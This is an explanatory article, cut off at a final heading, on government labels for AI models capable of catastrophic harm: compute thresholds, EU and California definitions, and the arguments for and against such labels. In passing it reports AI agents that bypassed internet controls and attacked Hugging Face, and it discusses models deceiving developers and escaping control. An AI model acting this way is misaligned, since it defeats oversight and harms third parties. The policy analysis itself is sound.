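# Official Labels for AI Models Capable of Catastrophic Harm: How They Work and the Arguments For and Against Them

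## What an official risk label is

An official risk label, or designation, is a legal or executive act, or an automatic rule, that places an AI model or its developer in a class treated as capable of very large harm. The European Union has a class of models "with systemic risk". California regulates "frontier models", and South Korea has safety duties for what its press calls "high-performance AI". The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, can designate a model as a "covered frontier model". None of the labels now in force carried any duties before August 2025.

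### The models and how to measure them

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and translating, whereas a spam filter does only one. Other companies can build the model into products that its developer never planned. The developer trains the model on a very large amount of data, and whatever the model learns to do carries over into every product built on it. For that reason, some lawmakers want rules for the model as well as for the products, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. American laws mostly use the term "foundation model" for nearly the same thing.

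A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples from March 2025, but a list drawn up in December 2026 would include neither. Some statutes use a fixed threshold instead. California law defines a frontier model as any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model still counts as one long after better models have overtaken it.

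The number refers to training compute. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine its answers, to improve its output. This takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning operations on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules gives 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25, and California's threshold is 10^26. A data centre that performed 10^20 operations a second would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26.

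Compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model, and it is only a rough guide to the model's abilities. Capability evaluations test what the model can do. An evaluator may have the model look for flaws in software, attack its safeguards as a hostile user would (red-teaming), or measure how much further people get on a dangerous task with the model's help than without it (an uplift test). These tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but governments have mostly not settled what counts as failing one. Schwab and colleagues found in their sample of official documents that most provisions calling for a test specify neither the benchmark nor the failing score. Only two, one from the EU and one from Britain, mention uplift tests.

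### What the label is not

The EU's AI Act applies the label "high-risk" to certain uses of AI and "systemic risk" to certain models, regardless of how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers among the high-risk uses, and even a simple program can qualify if it helps decide who gets a job. Newspapers confuse these similar-sounding labels. For example, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) contrasted Korea's technical thresholds with an EU approach focused on uses such as recruitment and health care, although the EU already had a compute threshold for models that was lower than Korea's.

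AI companies also grade their own models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out its internal scale for dangerous abilities in its *Preparedness Framework*. The scale covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. The company's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" in the other two areas, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI chose the categories, set the levels and graded the model itself, so these ratings are not official labels. Even the top rating can reflect uncertainty as much as measured ability. When a model first reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such abilities. California requires large developers to publish thresholds of this kind and keep to them, which gives a company's rating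 some legal weight, but the state makes no finding of its own about the model.

A designation picks out a particular model and creates obligations, unlike a general government warning about AI. California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), opens with such a warning. In the full text, held in an online archive of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lawmakers express concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Companies' duties come from the definitions and clauses after that passage, which itself requires nothing of them.

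### The five parts of a designation

An official risk label has five parts: a harm that the government fears, a trigger that makes the label apply to a model, someone who decides whether the trigger has been met, consequences for the developer, and a way for a developer who thinks the label is wrong to have it removed. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 is a useful example, partly because it lacked one of these parts.

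The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" as general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws across many targets, or escape human control through deception. The definition included models whose developers had added safeguards against such uses.

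Until the Secretary of Commerce set a better threshold, reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. This trigger was cruder than the description of the harm, because it was based on the amount of computing used in training rather than on what a model could do. The two criteria may not identify the same models, and most later laws have the same mismatch.

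In practice, each company decided whether it had crossed the compute threshold, since it knew how much compute it used, but the Secretary of Commerce could change the threshold. Companies that crossed it had to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the model's parameters, how those parameters were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests. They did not need permission to train or release a model. A developer had no procedure for arguing that its model was harmless despite its size. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed every model from the class at once.

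### From the first order to the present

While Biden's order was still in force, California lawmakers tried to pass a stronger measure, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). It would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to develop, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, and to remain able to switch their models off.

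Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting more to its test for which models to label than to the idea of a label. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a test based on size would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, would burden the most basic functions of large ones, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence about what systems can do and on where people use them. He also accepted that there was a problem to solve, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

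Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani and colleagues published the group's conclusions in June 2025, noting that experts disagree on how probable severe harm is. They judged thresholds often imperfect but necessary, and wanted a way to change both the numbers and the things measured as the technology changed. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), described as the milder successor to SB 1047. SB 53 kept the compute threshold of 10^26 that Newsom had criticised, but attached lighter obligations to it. Developers must publish and report, but the law doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

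The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine them. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Trump administration abolished one federal label on its first day but created a narrower one within seventeen months. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 bases the new designation on cyber capabilities alone and lets developers choose whether to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a broader shift in federal attention from AI safety to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

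### The labels now in force, and how rare they are

Four governments have a label in force as of December 2026. The EU treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also label models below that threshold, which it is reviewing. In California, SB 53 automatically covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and they must publish a transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers models that pass the same 10^26 threshold, use state-of-the-art technology and could have a broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Under the US federal order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal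 Register, 2026), the NSA director designates models based on a classified cyber test. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access but don't need a licence.

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. Both will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits.

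A label can also be in force without applying to any model. Jie reported that when the Korean act took effect in January 2026, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria for high-performance AI. Officials had also promised a grace period of at least a year, and the maximum fine under the act is 30 million won (about $20,300).

Outside these places such labels are rare. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty "middle-power" jurisdictions, which host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. (The EU counts as one of the twenty, and France and Germany appear separately for their domestic rules.) Seventeen have a written definition of general-purpose AI or a related term such as generative AI. In fifteen of those, the definition covers any model that fits a verbal description or produces a certain kind of content.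 Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, and a power to designate. No other jurisdiction in the sample has adopted the EU's class for general-purpose models by name. Others have instead copied the AI Act's high-risk label for uses.

Most of what the researchers found elsewhere has little legal force. Only 22 percent of the provisions they recorded are in binding law, and only five binding instruments define general-purpose AI or a similar concept. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require developers to test their models, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Schwab and colleagues excluded all defence and national-security rules, many of which governments never publish, so an arrangement like the NSA's classified test could exist in several of the twenty countries without appearing in the count.

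The dispute over these labels is about whether a government should burden a developer because of harm its model could do but hasn't yet done. Critics object that the definitions are too vague for developers to know which harms and models they cover. They also consider the labels premature, since experts disagree on how likely catastrophic harm is and the science of testing for it is young. Many also argue that the focus on catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes, invasions of privacy and disruption at work.

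## The case for labelling models before they do harm

Supporters make five arguments for official labels. A label can direct scrutiny to a few models and spare the rest. It can take the decision about whether a model is dangerous away from the company that profits from releasing it. It can give a government legal grounds to act before harm occurs. It can keep careful developers from losing customers to careless ones. Finally, a rule written in advance can limit what the government itself can do. These arguments rest on different facts, so some may hold for a particular label when others don't.

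### Directing scrutiny to a few models

Only a few companies build frontier models, so a government can monitor them without hiring a large new staff. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argued that dangerous new abilities are most likely to appear first in frontier models. By studying these models, a government can learn which abilities many more people will soon have. Ball expected an ability that is expensive today to become about ten times cheaper within a year, as algorithms improve and computing costs fall.

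The same trend makes it hard to keep the class small. A fixed threshold gradually takes in ordinary models, including those of small firms that can't afford to comply. A label based on ability would also cover more and more models. By October 2026 Anthropic (2026) was treating even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model for high-volume work, as able to give significant help with making known chemical or biological weapons. A government can keep raising the threshold, but this frees older models from scrutiny when they are as dangerous as before. The best argument for raising it anyway is that society has had time to prepare for those models.

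A threshold can also miss frontier models. Ball points out that many thresholds predate "reasoning" models and would not have covered them. These models gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would rather regulate the companies than the models.

### Taking the judgement away from the developer

Where no official body grades models, developers grade their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the model, gives these definitions.

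Anthropic places a leading model on this scale by running automated tests, asking experts to probe the model, and watching people attempt difficult tasks with its help. Smaller models may get only the automated tests. Staff then compare the results with those of earlier models. The lower level, CB-1, has no clear pass mark. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model reaches it, but treats its recent models as if they do, and so adds automated filters that block requests for help with such weapons.

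Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, places the model at CB-1 rather than the higher level, CB-2, mainly because it still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research after reading only the abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without specialist knowledge missed. Anthropic still gave it broader biology safeguards than it gave Haiku 5.5, which is also rated CB-1, so the level alone doesn't determine the precautions.

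Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use it. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. In one exercise, people worked with it on scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

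In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted these results and agreed that the model was below CB-2, but asked what higher number would have put it above the line. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened, because someone may find a way around the weaknesses that currently hold these models back. This is a serious problem for a verdict that depends on those weaknesses. The estimate of expert time saved nearly doubled between two models, and Anthropic could defend leaving the verdict unchanged only by pointing to what the newer model still did badly.

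Anthropic also controls the definitions. Version 3.3 of its policy changed CB-2 from a level about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to one that requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the company called this a clarification. The new wording may be easier to test, but it looks harder to meet. When Anthropic kept the earlier Mythos 5 below CB-2, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in its system card, *claude fable 5*. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, which sounds closer to the old definition than the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for new weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic can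 change its safeguards as well. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same month the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

Outside testing only partly solves the problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days to test how Opus 5.5 might affect AI research. It was not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. A dispute over Mythos 5.2 shows why an independent verdict might matter. Anthropic had judged Opus 5.5 to be below its higher threshold for AI research, partly because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz,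 METR estimated by November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Mowshowitz thought the company should have declared that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold.

An official label could give the decision to people who don't profit from the release, but they would have no better test and would still have to decide which score is too high. They would also need the developers' help, since Gregory Smith observed in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) that machine-learning expertise is concentrated in industry and universities. Ball warns that regulators who know less than the companies find it hard not to defer to them. Some labels also leave the decision with developers, as in California, where developers determine whether the state's law covers them. The argument therefore supports designation by a public body with its own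 testers more than labels in general. It also rests on a conflict of interest rather than a record of bad decisions, since even Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's process gives good results most of the time.

### Acting before harm

Courts usually deal with harm after it happens, which is little use if nobody can repair the damage. Smith proposed licences that could apply when a company assembles its computers, when it trains a model and when it releases the model. A rule that applied only at release would come too late if thieves had already copied the model from a poorly secured data centre. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to use predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as observed harms.

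The argument is most persuasive for open-weight models. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can monitor users and cut them off. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A developer can't do this once people have downloaded a model's parameters. Ball notes that those people can also remove the model's safeguards, often with very little computing power. Because a government can end a mistaken delay but can't recall files from thousands of private computers, it has a reason to examine an open-weight model before release even when the evidence of danger is weak.

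It is also a reason to give officials the power to delay a release, which the American labels mostly don't do. One country's label also can't stop a developer elsewhere from posting a model for anyone to download. And if the model is harmless, a delay holds back its benefits for no gain in safety. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, though he thought this could change. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the harm is, and critics and supporters would disagree about how likely it must be to justify one.

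### Protecting careful developers from careless ones

Safeguards can make a developer lose customers. Filters for dangerous biology questions also block harmless ones, and a scientist who gets too many refusals can switch to another company's model. A developer that tests slowly may also lose business to faster competitors. Developers could agree on a standard among themselves, but Ball points out that even sharing safety information directly with competitors could expose them to antitrust investigations. A public rule would put the same burden on all of them.

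Anthropic's conduct fits this account, though it doesn't prove it. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic described the model as its first release since it had called for "pacing the frontier", and also as "the new leading model". A company might act this way because it wanted the whole industry to slow down but thought it would lose too much by doing so alone, or because it simply wanted to win. Voluntary promises are also easy to change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that version 3.0 of the policy broke commitments many people had relied on and made flexibility its main principle.

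A common scale would let regulators compare the danger of different companies' models. Developers' private scales don't allow this, because levels such as OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's CB-1 have different definitions. Official labels don't yet provide a common scale either, because the EU and California use different compute thresholds. They also can't protect a careful developer from foreign competitors that the labelling rules don't cover. In 2025, Ball saw no path to international rules, given the rivalry between the United States and China.

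### Restraining the government

A government can restrict models without a general rule for which ones are dangerous, as the United States did with an export order in June 2026. If lawmakers instead publish a criterion before they know which companies will meet it, officials have less room to punish critics or favour friends, and developers can plan. A compute threshold works well for this because a company can calculate in advance whether it will cross it. The NSA's test for covered frontier models is classified, which makes it poorly suited to this purpose.

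Even a published rule can expand in scope. The Biden administration began restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022 with narrow controls aimed at China. According to Ball, chips kept reaching China through smuggling and legal grey areas, and within a little over two years the government was trying to regulate advanced chips, large data centres and frontier models around the world. He also expects doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens to lobby any central regulator for protection. Lawmakers could limit these pressures by fixing the criterion and its consequences in statute, but a fixed criterion soon goes out of date, and giving officials more freedom to update the label weakens the rule's limits on them.

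### Regulating uses instead

Lawmakers could regulate what people do with models instead of the models themselves. Fraud and hacking are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and prosecutors can enforce the law without predicting a model's abilities. Ball thinks this should remain the main way to police illegal conduct involving AI. Regulating use largely meets the concern about arbitrary government, because the law already defines the offences, and it spares the developers of harmless models. Some use-based laws, however, require paperwork before any harm occurs. Ball cites Colorado's 2024 law on AI systems and the EU's assessments of effects on fundamental rights. Such rules can burden companies throughout the economy, whereas labelling would concentrate scrutiny on a few models.

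Prosecuting users also does little to change what developers do. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Police would have to pursue each case, while the developer might have no duty to prevent more frauds. Prosecution therefore doesn't answer three of the arguments for labels: the developer would still judge its own model, it could still save money by being careless, and officials would have no grounds to intervene before a release.

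### Relying on liability

Liability lets victims sue a developer for damages without requiring the government to predict which models are dangerous. Courts can adapt the law to harms as they appear, and the prospect of a large payment gives developers a reason to be careful before release. Ball, who opposes relying on liability for frontier development, accepts that it almost certainly applies to some harms already. He also says recent American reforms, such as caps on some damages and stricter standards for scientific evidence, have made the system more predictable.

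Lawsuits leave the final judgement to a judge or jury and make carelessness expensive, so they partly address the arguments about self-grading and competition. They also focus on models that have caused harm and leave most others alone. They can prevent harm only by deterrence, but this could be powerful for open-weight models. Because a closed model can always have stronger safeguards, Ball expects developers of open-weight models to face something close to strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was. He considers this a flaw, but people who fear irreversible releases might welcome it. However, deterrence weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns.

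Liability is weakest at giving developers a clear rule in advance. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, based on whatever cases reached them. Most suits end in dismissal or settlement and set no precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. Ball also compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers don't pay damages when customers misuse them. The comparison is weaker for the dangers that labels address, because AI developers, unlike telephone companies, test whether their products could help someone make a weapon and can therefore foresee some of the worst misuse.

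### Private certification

Ball proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies and undergo an audit each year. In return, they would be immune from tort suits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it wouldn't cover harm from a model that escaped from their own systems. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. Ball included this penalty to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

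Having an outside auditor judge the developer would reduce the conflict of interest, although the developer would choose the auditor. The commission would have no broad power to write rules, which would limit arbitrary intervention. Ball also expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than government agencies and to have more reliable funding. But these bodies would scrutinise only the developers that volunteered, who might not have the most dangerous models.

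A careless company could skip certification and risk lawsuits, so its careful competitors would still bear costs that it avoided. If courts rarely held developers responsible for misuse, immunity would be worth little and few might join. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, which would produce several scales rather than one. None of them could forbid a release, and withdrawing a developer's immunity would not retrieve an open-weight model. Ball suggests that lawmakers could also limit full immunity to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then have less to gain from certification in the catastrophic cases that official labels address.

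## How the laws define catastrophic harm, and whether the definitions are too vague

A government that labels AI models as capable of catastrophic harm has to decide which harms are large enough to count. California's SB 53 uses numbers to define "catastrophic risk", while the EU's AI Act describes "systemic risk" in words. Critics say both definitions are too vague to follow. They are right about some of the wording, but the most exact parts of California's definition have also caused problems.

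### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The text of California's SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, sets the size threshold for catastrophic harm at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would be large enough. The synopsis in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for legislators, mentions only deaths and damage, which makes the threshold look higher than it is. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), harm in the range of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars fits both California's definition and the most severe tier of China's national plan for natural disaster relief.

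The law defines a risk, so it can apply before anyone comes to harm. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it can arise while a developer is building, storing, using or releasing the model. All the deaths, injuries or damage must come from one incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
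- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The list leaves out some large harms. If a popular model gave thousands of patients the wrong dose of a drug, it would not have helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or escaped anyone's control. The condition about human oversight also has the odd effect that a gang's use of a model to attack a power grid could fall inside the definition if the gang left the model unsupervised, but outside it if the gang supervised every step.

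The model must also contribute materially to the harm. If a terrorist used it only to translate a bus timetable, its developer would not be responsible for a catastrophic risk. The act restates this requirement by excluding harm that a model causes together with other software if the model's contribution was not material.

Another exclusion covers information that the public can already find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. A recipe from a chemistry textbook is an easy example. A working protocol that a model assembles from forty scientific papers is harder to classify, because the protocol itself was not public, even though every fact was. Lawful activity by the federal government and falls in share value don't count either. Without the rule on shares, an embarrassing incident that cut a company's market value by $1 billion might have counted as catastrophic harm.

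Legislators added several of these exclusions late to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The act's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition that covers any foundation model, not just those above the compute threshold, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from one of its smaller models.

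### The EU's two definitions

The AI Act defines a model's capabilities separately from the danger it poses. Under *Article 3*, point 64, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its abilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, with no fixed level of ability.

Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means through the products other companies build on the model.

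The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities determines which models get the label, usually through a presumption based on training compute. Its definition of systemic risk describes the dangers that developers of those models must look for and reduce. The label is "with systemic risk", but the Act's classification rule doesn't list such a risk as a separate condition, so, read literally, it could give the label to a model that poses no systemic risk.

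Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh find this confusing and reject the literal reading in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026). They argue that a model should get the label only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses an actual systemic risk. A very capable model with near-perfect guardrails could then avoid the label. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because it thinks a developer with good safeguards still has a systemic risk to manage.

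The word "specific" is harder to interpret. Hacker and colleagues describe several possible readings. A strict reading could cover only dangers that exist solely in the most advanced models. Hardly anything would then qualify, because older models can also give some help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A broad reading could include any danger from an ability that advanced models have, even if older ones share it. Writing text is such an ability, so mass discrimination and widespread false information could count.

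They conclude that the law supports a reading between these, although they would prefer a more open one. On this reading, a risk is systemic if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose an older model creates a 1 in 1,250 chance each year of an attack that kills 2,000 people, and a newer one raises the chance to 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives 1.6 expected deaths a year for the older model and 2 for the newer one. The Act provides no way to tell whether this 25% increase is significant. If both models created the same risk, it would not be systemic on this reading, however many people it threatened.

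A relative standard also shifts as better models appear. An older model can stop being among the most advanced while people still use it in the same products, with the same dangers. If progress stalled, it would become hard to say which models were the most advanced. Hacker and colleagues think it is a mistake to tie systemic risk to the frontier at all. They point to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of real women and girls.

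They also criticise the requirement of an impact on the EU market. It could be read narrowly to cover only commercial losses, which would exclude much discrimination and damage to democratic debate. They prefer to treat the market as a creation of law that includes fundamental rights. The definition partly supports this reading because it lists harm to rights as one cause of an impact on the market, but it still requires that impact.

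### The risks that the Code of Practice singles out

Developers get more concrete guidance from the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains one way to comply with the Act. Its European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every developer who signs must assess:

- **Weapons:** the model makes it easier to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or makes them worse.
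- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Manipulation is the main addition to California's list. The cyber category is also wider than California's because it includes help for human attackers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include major accidents, invasions of privacy, and risks to non-human welfare and from the concentration of power. Hacker and colleagues doubt that these will get much attention. They note that the four risks above leave out discrimination and false information, and that the negotiators argued over whether including threats to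 fundamental rights would make developers' costs too uncertain.

### Three invented cases and a real one

Suppose a model gives a chemist expert-level help with a nerve agent, and the chemist releases it in a European railway station, killing 40 people and injuring nobody else. The attack falls below the threshold in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. But the definition covers risk, so the model may still have posed a catastrophic risk if the attack could easily have killed 200 people. The law requires developers to report harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and lawyers could dispute whether 40 deaths fit that description. However, a developer would have to report even one death if a model escaped human control and caused it.

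The EU definition has no minimum number of deaths. The Code singles out chemical weapons, and a poison attack in a station plainly harms public safety. The argument would be about whether the model made such an attack significantly more likely than older models did. (Article 3 separately defines a "serious incident", for which a single death is enough, but that term applies to AI systems in general and doesn't determine whether a risk is systemic.)

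Suppose unsupervised AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, attack airline booking systems in Europe and America. Flights stop for four days. The airlines lose $3 billion in fares, but repairing their computers costs only $20 million. An unsupervised cyberattack is on California's list, so whether this one meets the definition depends on whether lost income counts as lost property. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible" and doesn't mention income. A developer could argue that the airlines never owned the fares they failed to earn. The state could answer that the act excludes only losses in share value, which suggests that other financial losses count. It could also point out that the act requires courts to interpret it liberally.

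The same attack fits the EU definition more easily. Recital 110, one of the AI Act's explanatory passages, gives disruption of critical sectors and harm to economic security as examples of systemic risk. A four-day halt to European flights would also affect the EU market, even on the narrowest reading of the definition.

In the last invented case, an agent escapes its user's control and interferes with machinery at two factories, a month apart, seriously injuring 30 people at each. The total of 60 exceeds California's threshold, but neither event does alone. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so the state might treat the escaped agent's actions as one incident, while the developer would have every reason to count two. The developer would have to report both events either way, because a loss of control that causes any bodily injury is reportable. The EU has no single-incident rule, and its definition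 comes close to describing harm that recurs wherever companies install a model. It is unclear whether 60 injuries would count as a "significant" impact on the market.

An incident in 2026 tested the California law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state attorney general's account that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days in July. The agents had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. This looks like both an unsupervised cyberattack and an evasion of the developer's control, but it apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

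SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards that as a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company now wanted a tougher law. The attorney general's lawsuit relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

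Late changes to the bill probably explain the gap. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The fairly clear requirement of death or injury seems to have excluded this attack more than any vague wording did.

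### The objection that the words have no measure

A definition is too vague if careful people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it applies, and nothing in the law settles the question. Critics can argue that "foreseeable", "material" and "society as a whole" are too vague in this sense, because none of them has an agreed measure. Neither law specifies how likely a disaster must be.

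The most important omission is a probability threshold. One model might create a 1 in 10 chance each year of an attack that kills 60 people, and another a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of a plague that kills a million. Expected deaths are six a year from the attack and one a year from the plague. Someone who goes by expected deaths would worry more about the attack, but someone who most fears a disaster that society can't recover from would worry more about the plague. Both outcomes are large enough for SB 53, but the act provides no way to tell whether a one-in-a-million risk is "material". The EU defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but gives no method for combining them.

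"Foreseeable" could cover almost everything on California's list, since developers already test their models for help with weapons and cyberattacks and publish the results. If the word requires more than someone having imagined the disaster, the law doesn't specify how much more. "Society as a whole" is broader still, and it is hard to think of a large social effect it would exclude.

Scholars have made related complaints about the EU's use of "systemic risk", both in the AI Act and in its law on large online platforms. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each model such risks in legitimate but incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled way to choose between them. Hacker and colleagues also cite Palumbo, who is concerned about how much political discretion the concept gives, and to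 whom. People who want stricter rules worry about vagueness, as do companies that want lighter ones. Hacker and colleagues, for example, want the EU to recognise more systemic risks.

### How well the replies work

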